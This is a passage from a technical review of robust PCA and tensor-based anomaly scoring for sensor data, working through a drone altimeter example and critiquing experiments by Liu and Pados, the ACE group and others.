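Other shortcuts exist, though *Linear Convergence of a Proximal Alternating Minimization Method with Extrapolation* (2021) describes many of the early ones as heuristics whose results need not satisfy any optimality condition. In *Two Proposals for Robust PCA using Semidefinite Programming*, McCoy and Tropp (2010) guarantee that, for one component, their randomised method very probably reaches at least close to 80 per cent of the maximum total. However, a high total does not ensure an accurate direction. In the altimeter example, a vertical line reaches 88 per cent of the maximum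 even though it is 45 degrees from the true direction.

### Reweighting samples by their residuals

L1-PCA on its own left the altimeter line 17 degrees off. Liu and Pados improve on it by using the first fit to decide how much each sample should count in the next one:

1. Fit an L1 subspace to all the samples.
2. Calculate each sample's residual d, its ordinary straight-line distance from the subspace.
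3. Give each sample the weight 1/d, then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to one.
4. Multiply each sample by its weight, fit a new L1 subspace, and return to step 2.

The weight is a conformity score, since a high value means a good fit. The weights in a batch always add up to one, so a weight of 0.1 is high among 1,000 samples and low among four. Liu and Pados rank outliers by the final residuals. Deciding how large a residual should trigger an alarm is a separate problem.

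After the first fit in the altimeter example, the weights are 0.34 for (2, 2), 0.23 for (3, 3), 0.34 for (−2, −2) and 0.10 for the bad sample. The next fit gives a line at 52 degrees, and the one after that gives a line at 48 degrees.

| Fit | Angle | Residual of (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | Residual of (3, 3) | Residual of (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 68° | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| L1-PCA | 62° | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
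| One reweighting | 52° | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Two reweightings | 48° | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| True line | 45° | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |

Under ordinary PCA, the bad sample barely stands out from (3, 3). After two reweightings, the bad sample's residual is about 20 times larger than any other. The table also shows that (3, 3) gets a lower weight than (2, 2) after the first fit, although both are correct. This happens because (3, 3) is further from the origin, where a tilted line misses by more. For the same reason, a bad sample close to the origin can have a small residual and a high weight.

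The residual shows that the sample is bad but not which altimeter is at fault, just as comparing the 737 MAX's two sensors could not show which one was wrong. The point on the true line nearest to (0, 6) is (3, 3), so the residual is three metres in each reading. Tensor scores are one attempt to locate the bad entry.

The calculation so far omits the method's limit on how much a weight can change. Liu and Pados set this limit because the residuals of the good samples approach zero as the line approaches those samples, so the inverse weights grow without bound. From the second round on, no weight may rise or fall by more than a fraction β<sup>k−1</sup> of its previous value, where k is the round number and β is a constant between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent in round two and 25 per cent in round three. The program stops when the weights hardly change.

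This guarantees that the weights settle, even if the line is still wrong, because the rule allows ever smaller changes. In the altimeter example with β at 0.5, the line reaches 49 degrees in the second round and eventually stops at about 47.3. The good samples should gain far more weight, but after the first round a weight can grow by a factor of at most 2.4, however long the program runs. With β at 0.9, the maximum factor is about 1,700, and the line ends almost exactly at 45 degrees. Liu and Pados do not report the value they used.

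*Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares Algorithms for L1-Norm Principal Component Analysis* (Park and Klabjan, 2016) uses the same limit on a related problem, which it solves by repeatedly applying ordinary PCA to weighted data. Park and Klabjan prove that the weights converge, but note that convergence of the components is harder to show because a slight change in a matrix can change its principal directions. They also note that with β close to 1, the limit rarely matters in the early rounds. Neither paper proves that the subspace is right once the weights settle.

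### Tests on satellite images and glass

Liu and Pados tested their method on two public data sets. In Satimage, each sample consists of 36 numbers from a satellite image of a piece of land. They treated five kinds of soil as normal and cotton crops as outliers. In each of 20 runs, they drew 10 normal samples and 5 outliers at random, fitted a two-dimensional subspace to all 15 without using the labels, and ranked the samples by residual. In Glass, each sample has nine measurements. Each run used 20 samples of window glass as normal data and 5 samples of tableware as outliers.

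They compared the rankings by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of outliers detected against the false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen normal sample. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

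| Method | Satimage | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted L1-PCA | 0.998 | 0.971 |
| Plain L1-PCA | 0.968 | 0.920 |
| LODES | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| LOF | 0.861 | 0.946 |
| Ordinary PCA | 0.545 | 0.730 |

LOF (local outlier factor) finds samples in sparser surroundings than their neighbours. LODES rearranges the data so that similar samples lie close together, then applies LOF.

Ordinary PCA did much worse than the L1 methods on both data sets, and little better than guessing on Satimage. Reweighting helped on both. The lead over LODES on Glass is much less convincing. Each run contains 100 pairs of one outlier and one normal sample, so a difference of 0.008 is less than one pair per run, and Liu and Pados don't report how much the results varied between runs. The Satimage runs were also not fully independent, because they needed 100 draws of cotton from a pool of only 71 samples, so some samples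 must have appeared more than once.

A high area doesn't mean that a detector is ready for use. On Glass, the reweighted method caught every outlier only at a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, and LODES and LOF only at 40 per cent. The area also doesn't measure how clearly the scores separate. In the altimeter example, even ordinary PCA gives the bad sample the largest residual, so its area is a perfect 1 even though its line is 23 degrees off.

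The batches were tiny compared with a drone's log, and the share of outliers was high, at a third in Satimage and a fifth in Glass. The high share makes the test harder in one respect, because more outliers can distort the subspace. But the outliers were valid measurements of cotton and tableware, so the test measured how well the method separates a minority class from a majority. A drifting gyroscope or a stuck barometer produces a sequence of related errors, and neither data set contains such sequences. Grouping five kinds of soil as "normal" is also artificial, because a program screening training data can score each class separately.

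Liu and Pados do not explain why they chose two dimensions, though the choice probably affected the results. A subspace with too few dimensions leaves out some of the normal variation, so good samples get large residuals. One with too many can pass through the outliers as well. In the altimeter example, a two-dimensional subspace would contain every possible sample, and all the residuals would be zero. An operator without labels has no ROC curve to help choose the number of dimensions. Liu and Pados also don't mention subtracting the mean from the data. If they didn't subtract it, one of the two directions may have mainly pointed from the origin towards the average sample.

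In another experiment, Liu and Pados separated moving objects from the background in 80 frames of surveillance video. They processed eight frames at a time, cut each frame into 1,296 overlapping blocks, and treated the eight versions of a block as eight samples. The two-dimensional subspace gave the background, and the residual at each pixel gave the moving object. Plain L1-PCA left "ghosts" where an object that had been part of the background started to move, and reweighting produced a cleaner picture. As evidence, they show four example frames but report no numerical score.

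### How much contamination L1-PCA withstands

Statisticians measure an estimate's robustness by its breakdown point, roughly the share of bad data needed to distort it without limit. The median has a breakdown point of one half. McCoy and Tropp note that the mean absolute deviation, the measure of spread that L1-PCA maximises, has a breakdown point of zero, the same as the standard deviation. The mean absolute deviation tolerates moderate contamination better than the standard deviation does, but one large enough error can still ruin it.

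If the bad altimeter sample were (0, 60) instead of (0, 6), L1-PCA would put the line at 84 degrees, almost as far off as ordinary PCA. A sensor that occasionally outputs an extremely large number could therefore badly distort a plain L1 fit, though a simple range check would catch many such readings first.

Reweighting helps here because it largely removes the effect of a sample's size; absolute values have little to do with it. If a sample becomes ten times larger, so does its residual, and dividing one by the other cancels the change. An outlier's size therefore matters only in the first fit and the step limit. In the example with (0, 60), repeated reweighting without the limit still brings the line to 45 degrees but takes more rounds. With the limit and a β of 0.5, the line gets stuck at about 55 degrees.

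Lerman and Maunu discuss a simpler way to remove the effect of size, by scaling every sample to length one before fitting. L1-PCA then puts the altimeter line at 56 degrees whether the bad reading is 6 or 60. They warn that scaling can discard useful information, because samples very close to the origin then count as much as the rest. For a hovering drone, many such samples would be mostly noise.

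The number and direction of the bad samples also matter, because the procedure finds the line that fits most samples. Suppose several bad samples all have a first reading of zero, like (0, 6), so that they lie on a vertical line. Without the step limit, each reweighting multiplies the error in the fitted line's slope by the number of bad samples divided by the number of good ones. With one bad sample and three good ones, the error shrinks to a third each time. With three of each, it stays the same. With four bad samples and three good ones, it grows, the line turns towards the vertical, and the good samples end up with the largest residuals.

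Lerman and Maunu explain that any method for this problem needs the good samples to spread out across their subspace and the bad ones not to line up too strongly along another. When the bad samples point in many directions, some methods can handle a majority of them. One such method is Tyler's M-estimator, a robust estimate of how the quantities vary together. If the good data lie exactly on a subspace of d dimensions out of D, it recovers that subspace as long as the ratio of good to bad samples exceeds d/(D − d) and neither group has any special alignment. For ten quantities and a three-dimensional subspace, up to 70 per cent of the samples could be bad. But a single faulty barometer violates the alignment condition, because its errors all change the same one of the ten numbers and so point in the same direction. Sensor faults may therefore be harder to handle than randomly scattered outliers,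 even when there are fewer of them.

As of 2018, Lerman and Maunu knew of no proof that L1-PCA recovers the right subspace or withstands a given amount of contamination. They also summarise an earlier comparison on synthetic data, in which McCoy and Tropp's approximate version was among the methods that weren't accurate enough. That result doesn't cover exact L1-PCA or Liu and Pados's reweighted method, but it is a reason not to assume that a method is accurate because it has "L1" in its name.

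*Non-Greedy L21-Norm Maximization for Principal Component Analysis* (Nie and Huang, 2016) argues that maximising projections may be the wrong way to make PCA robust, because it loses the link between large projections and small residuals. The altimeter example supports this. The L1 line at 62 degrees has a larger total projection than the true line, but its residuals add up to 5.7 metres, compared with 4.2 for the true line. A program that minimised the sum of the residuals would have found the true line. With more than one component, the L1 total also depends on which perpendicular directions describe the subspace, so the same plane can get different totals.

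Minimising residuals is also NP-hard in general, and it too fails if one error is large enough. In the altimeter example, the best line jumps to the vertical once the bad reading exceeds about 9.9 metres. Statisticians have developed other estimators with a positive breakdown point, and *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) reviews several that combine a robust estimate of the data's spread with the same distance-to-subspace score. *Modal Principal Component Analysis* (2020) derives a lower bound on the number of outliers that the direction fitted by its own robust method can withstand. An engineer can calculate this bound from carefully collected, nearly clean data and use it to estimate how many outliers the method will tolerate in operation. This would be valuable for a drone, provided the preliminary flights resemble the later ones.

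The success of reweighting also raises the possibility that L1-PCA isn't the main source of the improvement. Fast Median Subspace was one of the most accurate methods in Lerman and Maunu's own simulations, and the fastest of that group. It repeatedly applies ordinary PCA, dividing each squared residual by its size before squaring in the previous round. On the four altimeter samples, two rounds move the line from 68 degrees to 62 and then 55, and further rounds bring it closer to 45. This is slower than the L1 version, but each round needs only standard linear algebra and no search over signs. Liu and Pados compared their method with plain ordinary PCA and plain L1-PCA, but not with reweighted ordinary PCA, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the L1 norm.

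## Finding the bad entry in many-way and streaming data

A program that compares only two altimeters cannot identify which one is wrong. Tensor methods also compare readings over time and between drones, and they give each reading its own score.

### One wrong reading among twelve

Suppose two drones take off together. Drone A climbs at one metre per second and drone B at two. Each records its height for three seconds with a barometer and a satellite receiver.

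| Time | A, barometer | A, receiver | B, barometer | B, receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 2 | **10** | 4 |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

After two seconds, drone B's barometer should read 4 metres, but it reads 10. Three fibres (single lines of numbers through the block) cross at this entry, one for each mode. The sensor fibre is (10, 4), although the two instruments should agree. The time fibre is (2, 10, 6) instead of (2, 4, 6). The drone fibre is (2, 10), although drone B should be twice as high as drone A. No other entry lies on more than one of these fibres, so a program that can recognise bad fibres can find the bad entry where they cross.

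### Unfolding and the Tucker model

PCA works on matrices, so the program first has to unfold the tensor. It places all the fibres along one mode side by side as the columns of a matrix. The table above is already the unfolding along time, because each column holds one instrument's readings in order. The unfolding along the sensor mode has two rows and six columns, and each column holds one pair of barometer and receiver readings. A block of ten quantities, 1,000 moments and five drones has three unfoldings, measuring 10 by 5,000, 1,000 by 50, and 5 by 10,000.

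The Tucker model describes a tensor with one subspace per mode and a small tensor, the core, that links them. Without the error, every height in the example equals the drone's climbing rate multiplied by the time. One direction per mode is therefore enough: (1, 1) for the sensors, (1, 2, 3) for time and (1, 2) for the drones. The core is a single number that sets the overall scale. More complicated data need several directions per mode, and the model becomes:

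x<sub>ijk</sub> ≈ Σ g<sub>pqr</sub> u<sub>ip</sub> v<sub>jq</sub> w<sub>kr</sub>

Here x<sub>ijk</sub> is the reading of sensor i at time j on drone k. The columns of u, v and w are the directions for the three modes, g is the core, and the sum runs over p, q and r.

The ordinary Tucker method chooses the subspaces that maximise the sum of the squared entries of the core, so a few extreme readings can distort it just as they distort ordinary PCA. *L1-norm Tucker Tensor Decomposition* (Chachlakis, Prater-Bennette and Markopoulos, 2019) maximises the sum of the absolute values instead. Exact solutions exist only for special cases, so the paper offers two approximate methods. L1-HOSVD applies L1-PCA to each unfolding separately. L1-HOOI starts from that result and refits the subspace for one mode at a time, after compressing the data along the other modes using their current subspaces. No step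 lowers the sum of absolute values, so it converges, though not necessarily to the highest possible value.

In one test, Chachlakis, Prater-Bennette and Markopoulos added large errors to a synthetic tensor of 225,000 entries and tried to reconstruct the original. L1-HOSVD had a smaller error with 400 bad entries than ordinary HOSVD had with 40. They obtained a similar result for L1-HOOI in *L1-Norm Higher-Order Orthogonal Iterations for Robust Tensor Analysis*, where 80 bad entries out of 80,000 clearly distorted the results of the ordinary methods but hardly affected those of the L1 methods.

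### Two algorithms that score every entry

The ACE group published two algorithms in 2019 that turn these subspaces into scores. The version by Tountas and colleagues described in their paper on conformity evaluation works as follows:

1. Unfold the tensor along each mode and fit an L1 subspace to each unfolding.
2. Project every fibre onto the subspace for its mode, and give the length of the projection to every entry in the fibre.
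3. For each entry, multiply the lengths from its three fibres by weights that add up to one, and add the results.
4. Subtract the smallest sum in the tensor from every sum, then divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest.
5. Multiply each original entry by its score, refit the subspaces, and return to step 2 until the scores hardly change.

The user chooses the weights in step 3 according to how important each mode is, for example one third each. Step 4 puts every score between 0 and 1.

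*Iteratively Re-weighted L1-PCA of Tensor Data*, by Tountas, Chachlakis and colleagues, keeps the same score but fits the subspaces with L1-HOOI, so the fit in each mode takes the others into account. In the paper, 0 marks the least conforming entries and 1 the most conforming. The alert value on Florida Atlantic University's project page uses the opposite scale. Subtracting a score from 1 converts it to the other scale. An engineer who confuses the two would trust the worst readings and send the best ones to an analyst.

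### A long projection is not the same as a good fit

The single-matrix method of Liu and Pados scores a sample by its residual, while the tensor algorithms use the length of the projection. The expectation in both tensor papers is that this length is small for outliers and large for good data. This holds if all the fibres are equally long, because a longer projection then leaves a smaller residual, by Pythagoras's theorem. The expectation can fail badly when the fibres differ in length.

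The four altimeter samples from the discussion of L1-PCA show this even in a single mode. Suppose the program has found the true line at 45 degrees. The good sample (3, 3) has a projection of 4.2 metres, and the good samples (2, 2) and (−2, −2) have projections of 2.8 metres. The bad sample (0, 6) also has a projection of 4.2 metres, so it ties with (3, 3) as the most conforming. Its residual is 4.2 metres, while the good samples have residuals of zero.

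Adding modes doesn't necessarily help. The next table shows three scores for each of the two drones, calculated using the true direction in each mode and equal weights. The first is the published score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second divides each projection by the length of its fibre before averaging. The third averages the residuals, so a high value means a bad fit.

| Reading | Published score | Projection divided by length | Average residual (metres) |
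|---|---|---|---|
| B, barometer, 2 seconds (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 4.0 |
| B, barometer, 3 seconds | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| B, receiver, 2 seconds | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| B, receiver, 3 seconds | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A, either instrument, 1 second | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The published score ranks the wrong reading as the most conforming of all twelve and two correct readings as the least conforming. The score mostly measures height. If the barometer had read 0 metres instead of 10, that reading would have scored low, but three correct readings from drone A would have scored lower.

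The bad reading makes L1-PCA, which doesn't know the true directions, put the sensor line at 37 degrees instead of the correct 45. Reweighting the readings with one round of the mode-by-mode algorithm moves the line further off, to 24 degrees. The bad reading keeps its full weight of 1, while most of the correct ones are scaled down. The two readings in a correct pair can also be scaled by different amounts. Drone B's heights after three seconds, (6, 6), become roughly (4.7, 3.7), which is no longer on the true line. The single-matrix method avoids this unequal scaling because it gives each whole sample one weight.

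Subtracting the average from the data first wouldn't solve the problem, because readings close to the average would then have the shortest projections, and the most typical readings would look the least conforming.

### The worst score in perfect data

Because step 4 rescales the sums, it always gives 0 to the entry with the smallest sum, even if every reading is correct. If drone B's barometer had worked, both of drone A's readings after one second would still score 0, and both of drone B's readings after three seconds would score 1. On the project's alert scale, drone A would therefore start every such flight with two maximum alerts.

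Rescaled scores are also hard to compare between batches, which makes a fixed alarm threshold unreliable. One huge reading can stretch the range so far that all the other scores end up close to 0. If every sum is the same, the range is zero and the formula is undefined.

Dividing by length, as in the second column of scores, solves the first problem but not the second. It gives the wrong reading the lowest of the twelve scores. Without the error, however, every score would be exactly 1, and rescaling would divide by zero. With a little noise, rescaling would spread tiny differences between good readings over the whole range from 0 to 1. A program that divides by length should therefore not rescale the scores, which already lie between 0 and 1.

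Dividing by length would also balance the modes. In the block of ten quantities, 1,000 moments and five drones, a time fibre has 100 times as many readings as a sensor fibre, so its Euclidean length is about ten times as great if the readings are of similar size. With equal weights, the comparison over time would dominate the published score.

*Dynamic L1-Norm Tucker Tensor Decomposition* (Chachlakis, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2021) already uses a version of this correction. It scores each new slice of data by the squared length of its projection onto the subspaces, divided by the slice's own squared length. The score ranges from 1 for a slice that lies in the subspaces to 0 for one at right angles to them. For the altimeters, this formula gives 1 to the good samples and 0.5 to (0, 6).

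However, dividing by length makes the score depend on an error's relative size. If the first altimeter reads 100 metres and the second 106, the error is still six metres, but the score is 0.999. When both readings are near zero, a difference of a few centimetres can lower the score to 0.5. The residual is 4.2 metres for both six-metre errors, so it is probably the better basis for checking heights, where an operator cares about metres. Dividing by length suits data in which only the pattern matters and the overall strength varies, such as images under changing light.

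### Radio signals, brain recordings and Uber pick-ups

The experiments in the two 2019 papers show that the algorithms can produce good subspaces but provide much less evidence that the scores find bad entries.

In the first experiment, Tountas and colleagues simulated two radio transmitters and a receiver with a triangular array of antennas. Each transmitter sent ten symbols with its own eight-pulse signature. An interferer that shared one transmitter's signature was active with probability 0.3. The data formed a tensor of antenna by pulse by symbol. The researchers varied the interferer's strength and measured the error in each transmitter's estimated direction and signature over 5,000 runs. Their algorithm made smaller errors than ordinary HOSVD and an L1 method without reweighting.

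This is evidence that reweighting can help despite the problem with projection length, possibly because the simulated transmitters sent every symbol at the same strength, so the clean data varied less in length than a climbing drone's heights do. But the experiment measured only the accuracy of directions and signatures, not how often the score picked out the entries that the interferer had corrupted.

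The second experiment used EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 54 control subjects and six alcoholic subjects. Each recording lasted one second, with 256 samples from each of 64 electrodes. The researchers treated the alcoholic subjects as outliers and flagged the people whose recordings had the shortest projections onto the electrode and time subspaces. Over 100 runs, their method had a better ROC curve than ordinary HOSVD.

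This experiment scored each person as a whole, so it did not test whether the method can find a bad electrode or a bad moment. A recording with a weak signal would also have a short projection, even if its pattern were normal. The alcoholic subjects' recordings were valid measurements from a minority group, like the cotton fields in Liu and Pados's test.

Tountas and colleagues tested their joint-fitting algorithm on Uber pick-up counts from 150 postal codes, five drivers and six months, a tensor of 4,500 entries. They replaced between 5 and 50 per cent of the entries with random whole numbers from 10 to 100, then measured the total squared difference between each method's reconstruction and the original counts. Their algorithm had a smaller error at every level of corruption than ordinary HOSVD, ordinary HOOI and HORPCA, which separates a tensor into a simple part and scattered outliers.

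Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to finding individual bad entries. The researchers knew which entries they had replaced and could have reported how many received low scores, but they reported only the reconstruction error. They also didn't compare their method with L1-HOOI without reweighting, so the improvement may come mostly or entirely from the L1 fit rather than the scores.

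### Growing and sliding windows

These algorithms need a complete block of data before they start. A drone in flight receives new samples continuously, so its program needs a rule for which old ones to keep. A growing window keeps every sample. The estimate improves as long as the pattern stays the same, but each update takes more computation, and old data can hide a recent change. A sliding window keeps a fixed number of samples and discards the oldest when a new one arrives. The computation per update stays constant and the estimate adapts faster, but it is noisier. A fault that lasts longer than the window can fill it with bad data.

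Liu, Tountas and colleagues (2020), in *L1-Subspace Tracking for Streaming Data*, keep a fixed-size window of samples. When a new sample arrives, their method removes the sample with the lowest weight, whatever its age. It then weights the new sample by its residual from the previous subspace and refits using the reweighting of Liu and Pados. The search for plus and minus signs starts from the previous solution, so it usually needs fewer than ten sign reversals and often only one. Because the weights come from residuals, the tracker avoids the problem with projection length, but it scores whole samples rather than individual entries.

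The researchers tested the tracker on a network of 40 radio receivers that measured the power of a distant transmitter. An attack added 20 decibels to a random 8 per cent of the measurements. The tracker estimated the transmitter's true power more accurately than the competing tracking methods. Refitting each batch from scratch was slightly more accurate but took far too long for live use. The attack is a useful model of scattered manipulation, but continuously forging one receiver's signal would be a different and probably harder test.

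Discarding the sample with the lowest weight is a sensible way to remove an isolated outlier, but it could prevent the tracker from accepting a sudden, lasting change. Suppose the window holds 20 samples close to one line, and every new sample lies close to a different line. The first new sample has a large residual, so it receives the lowest weight, and the program discards it when the second arrives. The window could then keep holding 19 old samples and one new one indefinitely.

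Gradual change is easier to track, because each new sample lies close to the current subspace. In one experiment, the tracker followed two radio sources as their directions slowly crossed during 1,000 measurements. It also adapted when the lights went off in a surveillance video. The brightness changed suddenly, but the darker image stayed close to the same line through the origin, because it was roughly the original multiplied by a number less than one.

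### Telling an outlier from a lasting change

The dynamic method of Chachlakis and colleagues explicitly handles sudden changes. It compares each new slice's score with a threshold. If the slice passes, the method uses it to update the subspaces, discards the oldest slice in memory and empties a buffer of failed slices. If the slice fails, it goes into the buffer. When a set number of consecutive failures fills the buffer, the method treats the normal pattern as having changed and starts again using only the buffered slices.

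In a simulation with a buffer of four, the program rejected a single outlier almost every time and adapted to a new pattern soon after the buffer had filled. In another simulation, each new slice had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupted, so the buffer could contain outliers. The researchers compared their method with an otherwise identical one that used ordinary Tucker fitting, and only the L1 version recovered after the pattern changed. The comparison used only synthetic data, but it isolates the effect of the L1 norm, which Liu and Pados's experiments did not do.

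The method assumes that outliers are sporadic, which is risky for sensor faults. If a drone's barometer sticks, every later sample may fail the check. Once the buffer is full, the program includes the stuck barometer in its new normal pattern, and the scores recover while the fault continues. The program should therefore warn the operator when it restarts, because the restart may be the clearest sign of a permanent fault.

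The researchers also applied the method to 183 daily maps of Uber pick-ups around Manhattan. They used five weekdays, which they assumed had no outliers, to start the program and set its threshold. It then consistently flagged Saturdays and accepted almost all weekdays. The program had correctly detected that Saturday travel follows a different pattern, but the Saturday data weren't faulty.

### Locating the moment of change

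An engineer may also want to know when a sensor's behaviour changed. *Detection of change by L1-norm principal-component analysis* (Gallone, Varma and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that splits a recording into an earlier and a later part at many different points. For each split, it fits L1 components to both parts and records the largest sum of absolute projections on any one component in each. The split with the highest total of these two sums marks the change.

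Suppose two altimeters read (2, 2) and (3, 3), and then the first one sticks at zero, giving (0, 4) and (0, 5). Splitting the recording in the middle gives a total of 7.1 + 9 = 16.1. Splitting it after the first sample gives 15.2, and after the third gives 15.3. The middle split has the largest total because each part lies along a single line. If the drone climbed faster while both altimeters worked, all the samples would stay on one line and every split would have the same total.

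Gallone and colleagues report three experiments, each on a single recording:

| Data | Length | True change | Result with L1-PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 4 quantities | 200 samples | After sample 100 | Found |
| EEG, eyes open or closed, 14 electrodes | 767 samples | Sample 465 | Found exactly |
| Leg muscles and knee angle, sitting or standing, 5 channels | 1,986 samples | Sample 994 | Found |

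Ordinary PCA failed on both real recordings. The simulated test was easier than it looks because the program tried only every 25th split, which left few candidates, and because the total variance of the data more than doubled at the change.

All three recordings contained exactly one change, as the method assumes. There is always a highest total, so without a further test the method will report a change even in a recording that has none. The paper gives no false alarm rate. A drone's program would first have to decide whether any change had occurred. A normal flight also contains many real changes, such as the switch from climbing to hovering.

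### Delay and computing cost

A program can score one sample as soon as it arrives, but it needs several to recognise a lasting change. With the dynamic Tucker method, this delay is at least the time it takes to fill the buffer. At ten samples a second, a buffer of four samples takes 0.4 seconds to fill, and a buffer of 20, the size used in a video test, takes two seconds. A shorter buffer reduces the delay but makes it easier for a brief burst of interference to trigger a restart.

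The change detector can't detect a change until the window contains enough samples from after it to form a recognisable pattern. Gallone and colleagues don't report how many it needs. Their method also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate split requires two new fits. A window of 200 samples has 198 possible splits under their definition, so checking all of them takes 396 fits. Trying fewer splits reduces the computation but makes the estimated time of the change less precise.

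Subspace tracking needs much less computation. For a single component, the number of multiplications per new sample grows roughly as DN<sup>2</sup> multiplied by the number of sign reversals and by the number of reweighting rounds, where D is the number of quantities and N is the window length. Ten quantities, a window of 20, ten reversals and ten rounds require about 400,000 multiplications, ignoring constant factors. A small onboard computer can feasibly do this for ten samples a second. Doubling the window quadruples the number of multiplications.

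Liu and colleagues' program took an average of 0.0313 seconds to process each 40-number radio measurement on a desktop computer, compared with 0.0514 seconds for repeatedly running plain L1-PCA. The program fitted two components. At that speed it could handle about 32 measurements a second, too few for a gyroscope that produces 100 readings a second, although a drone's ten quantities would take less computation. A competing tracker called GRASTA was faster but less accurate in the radio attack test. The researchers had not yet found a way to choose the window length and number of components automatically, or a limit on how far the tracked subspace could be from the true one.

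### No published test on drone or vehicle logs

The ACE project uses a drone as an example to explain its purpose, but the group does not appear to have published a test of its conformity scores on sensor logs from a drone or road vehicle. The experiments above used radio signals, video, medical recordings, pick-up counts and synthetic data.

Some of the group's other work comes closer to the intended use. *Tensor Data Conformity Evaluation for Interference-Resistant Localization*, by Tountas, Sklivanitis and colleagues, covers navigation without GPS, using an antenna array that receives signals from beacons at known positions. It deals with one kind of radio sensor and doesn't compare different kinds, such as a barometer and a gyroscope. *Data Conformity Evaluation*, by Verzegnassi, Tountas and colleagues, applies the idea to attacks on networks of connected devices. The Florida Atlantic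 University dissertation *Connected Multi-Domain Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence* treats data-quality assurance as one of three central aspects of autonomous systems, alongside localization and communications.

The university may soon be better equipped for such a test. *FAU Engineering Lands U.S. DOD Grant for Testing Connected AI Autonomy* (Galoustian, 2025) reports a $799,759 grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research for a computing platform to test and evaluate networked autonomous systems.

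Other researchers have shown that tests on vehicle data are practical. The Southwest Research Institute fitted a Lincoln MKZ with lidar, GPS, wheel-speed and other sensors, and tried three anomaly detection methods on data with simulated faults. One, based on thresholds, detected most of the faults. For drones, researchers could use the data from real flights in the UAV-SEAD collection.

To test the tensor scores on such logs, an engineer would first have to align the flights, which differ in length and route, and then stack them into a block. Poor alignment would itself produce misfits. The experts' labels in UAV-SEAD cover stretches of time, not single readings, so researchers would also need to alter known readings in otherwise normal flights to test whether a score can find the bad entry. They would then count how many altered readings the program finds and how many good ones it flags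 by mistake.

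## Other references: past behaviour, physical models and other sensors

The L1 methods compare each reading with the rest of the data. A program can instead compare it with the machine's past behaviour, the prediction of a physical model, or another sensor. The reference determines which faults a score can reveal. For example, if a barometer has always read three metres too high, comparing it with its own past will not reveal the error, but comparing it with a satellite receiver can.

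### Past behaviour

To use past behaviour as the reference, an engineer records the machine while it works properly and trains a model on the recordings. This normal-only training assumes that the recordings contain no faults and cover everything the machine normally does.

One common model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *UAV Anomaly Detection Method Based on Convolutional Autoencoder*, describe the two steps with formulas of this form:

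h = f(W<sub>1</sub>x + b<sub>1</sub>)

x̂ = g(W<sub>2</sub>h + b<sub>2</sub>)

Here x is the input, h the compressed version and x̂ the rebuilt input. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x on normal data. The functions f and g are usually nonlinear, so the network can learn nonlinear relations, such as those between tilt and acceleration. The score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖, and a high value means a bad fit.

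Suppose a simple autoencoder receives the heights from a barometer and a satellite receiver, compresses them into their average, and outputs that average twice. It returns (50, 50) unchanged but turns (50, 60) into (55, 55), an error of 7.1 metres. This error equals the pair's distance from the 45-degree line, so PCA would give the same residual. But the network learned the line from earlier flights, so a fault in the current flight can't tilt it.

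One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal data instead. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere that holds nearly all the normal samples:

minimise R² + C Σ ξ<sub>i</sub>, subject to ‖φ(x<sub>i</sub>) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ<sub>i</sub> and ξ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0

The sphere has centre a and radius R. The term ξ<sub>i</sub> lets sample i lie outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for this. The function φ transforms the data first, so that a sphere in the transformed space can correspond to an irregular boundary in the original one. The score of a new sample z is ‖φ(z) − a‖² − R², which is positive when z lies outside the sphere.

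Both methods can catch combinations of readings that never occurred in normal flight, even if each reading is ordinary on its own. They miss any fault that was already in the recordings and raise false alarms when the machine does something new but harmless.

Training on a small set of recordings makes false alarms more likely. In *Data-driven Anomaly Detection for Quadcopter UAV Indoor Flight Platform*, Li, Liew and colleagues (2025) trained PCA, autoencoders and a related method on three normal flights of one or two minutes each. They flew the quadcopter with unbalanced propellers and, in another experiment, with about three centimetres cut from a propeller. In the data set they analysed most closely, PCA and two kinds of autoencoder responded clearly to the first two faulty flights, but only the ordinary autoencoder responded to the third. The normal and faulty flights took place one after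 the other, so battery voltage and temperature had also changed, which the researchers acknowledge can inflate the errors. They report no detection rates because they consider the data set too immature for a benchmark.

The University of York's guidance *Identifying sensing deviations*, which its developers tested on underwater gliders, recommends training on recordings from several machines in a fleet. The glider system learned from 100,000 samples of healthy deployments. Its developers used another 100,000 to choose the network's settings and 43,000, including seven kinds of anomaly, to test it. A new type of machine has no such recordings, so the guidance suggests training the system on data simulated with a physical model and then adapting it to the real machine.

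Extra information about what the machine is doing may also help. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) mentions autoencoders that receive auxiliary information along with the signal. If the input includes the climb command, for example, the network can learn that motors are louder during a climb.

For a self-driving car, the reference can be the images its software learned from. In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) trained a network to convert each camera image into a point on a high-dimensional sphere, with similar images close together. They fitted a probability distribution to the training images and scored each new image by its likelihood under that distribution. The score distinguished new driving scenes from familiar ones and helped predict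 how well another network would divide an image into objects such as roads and cars.

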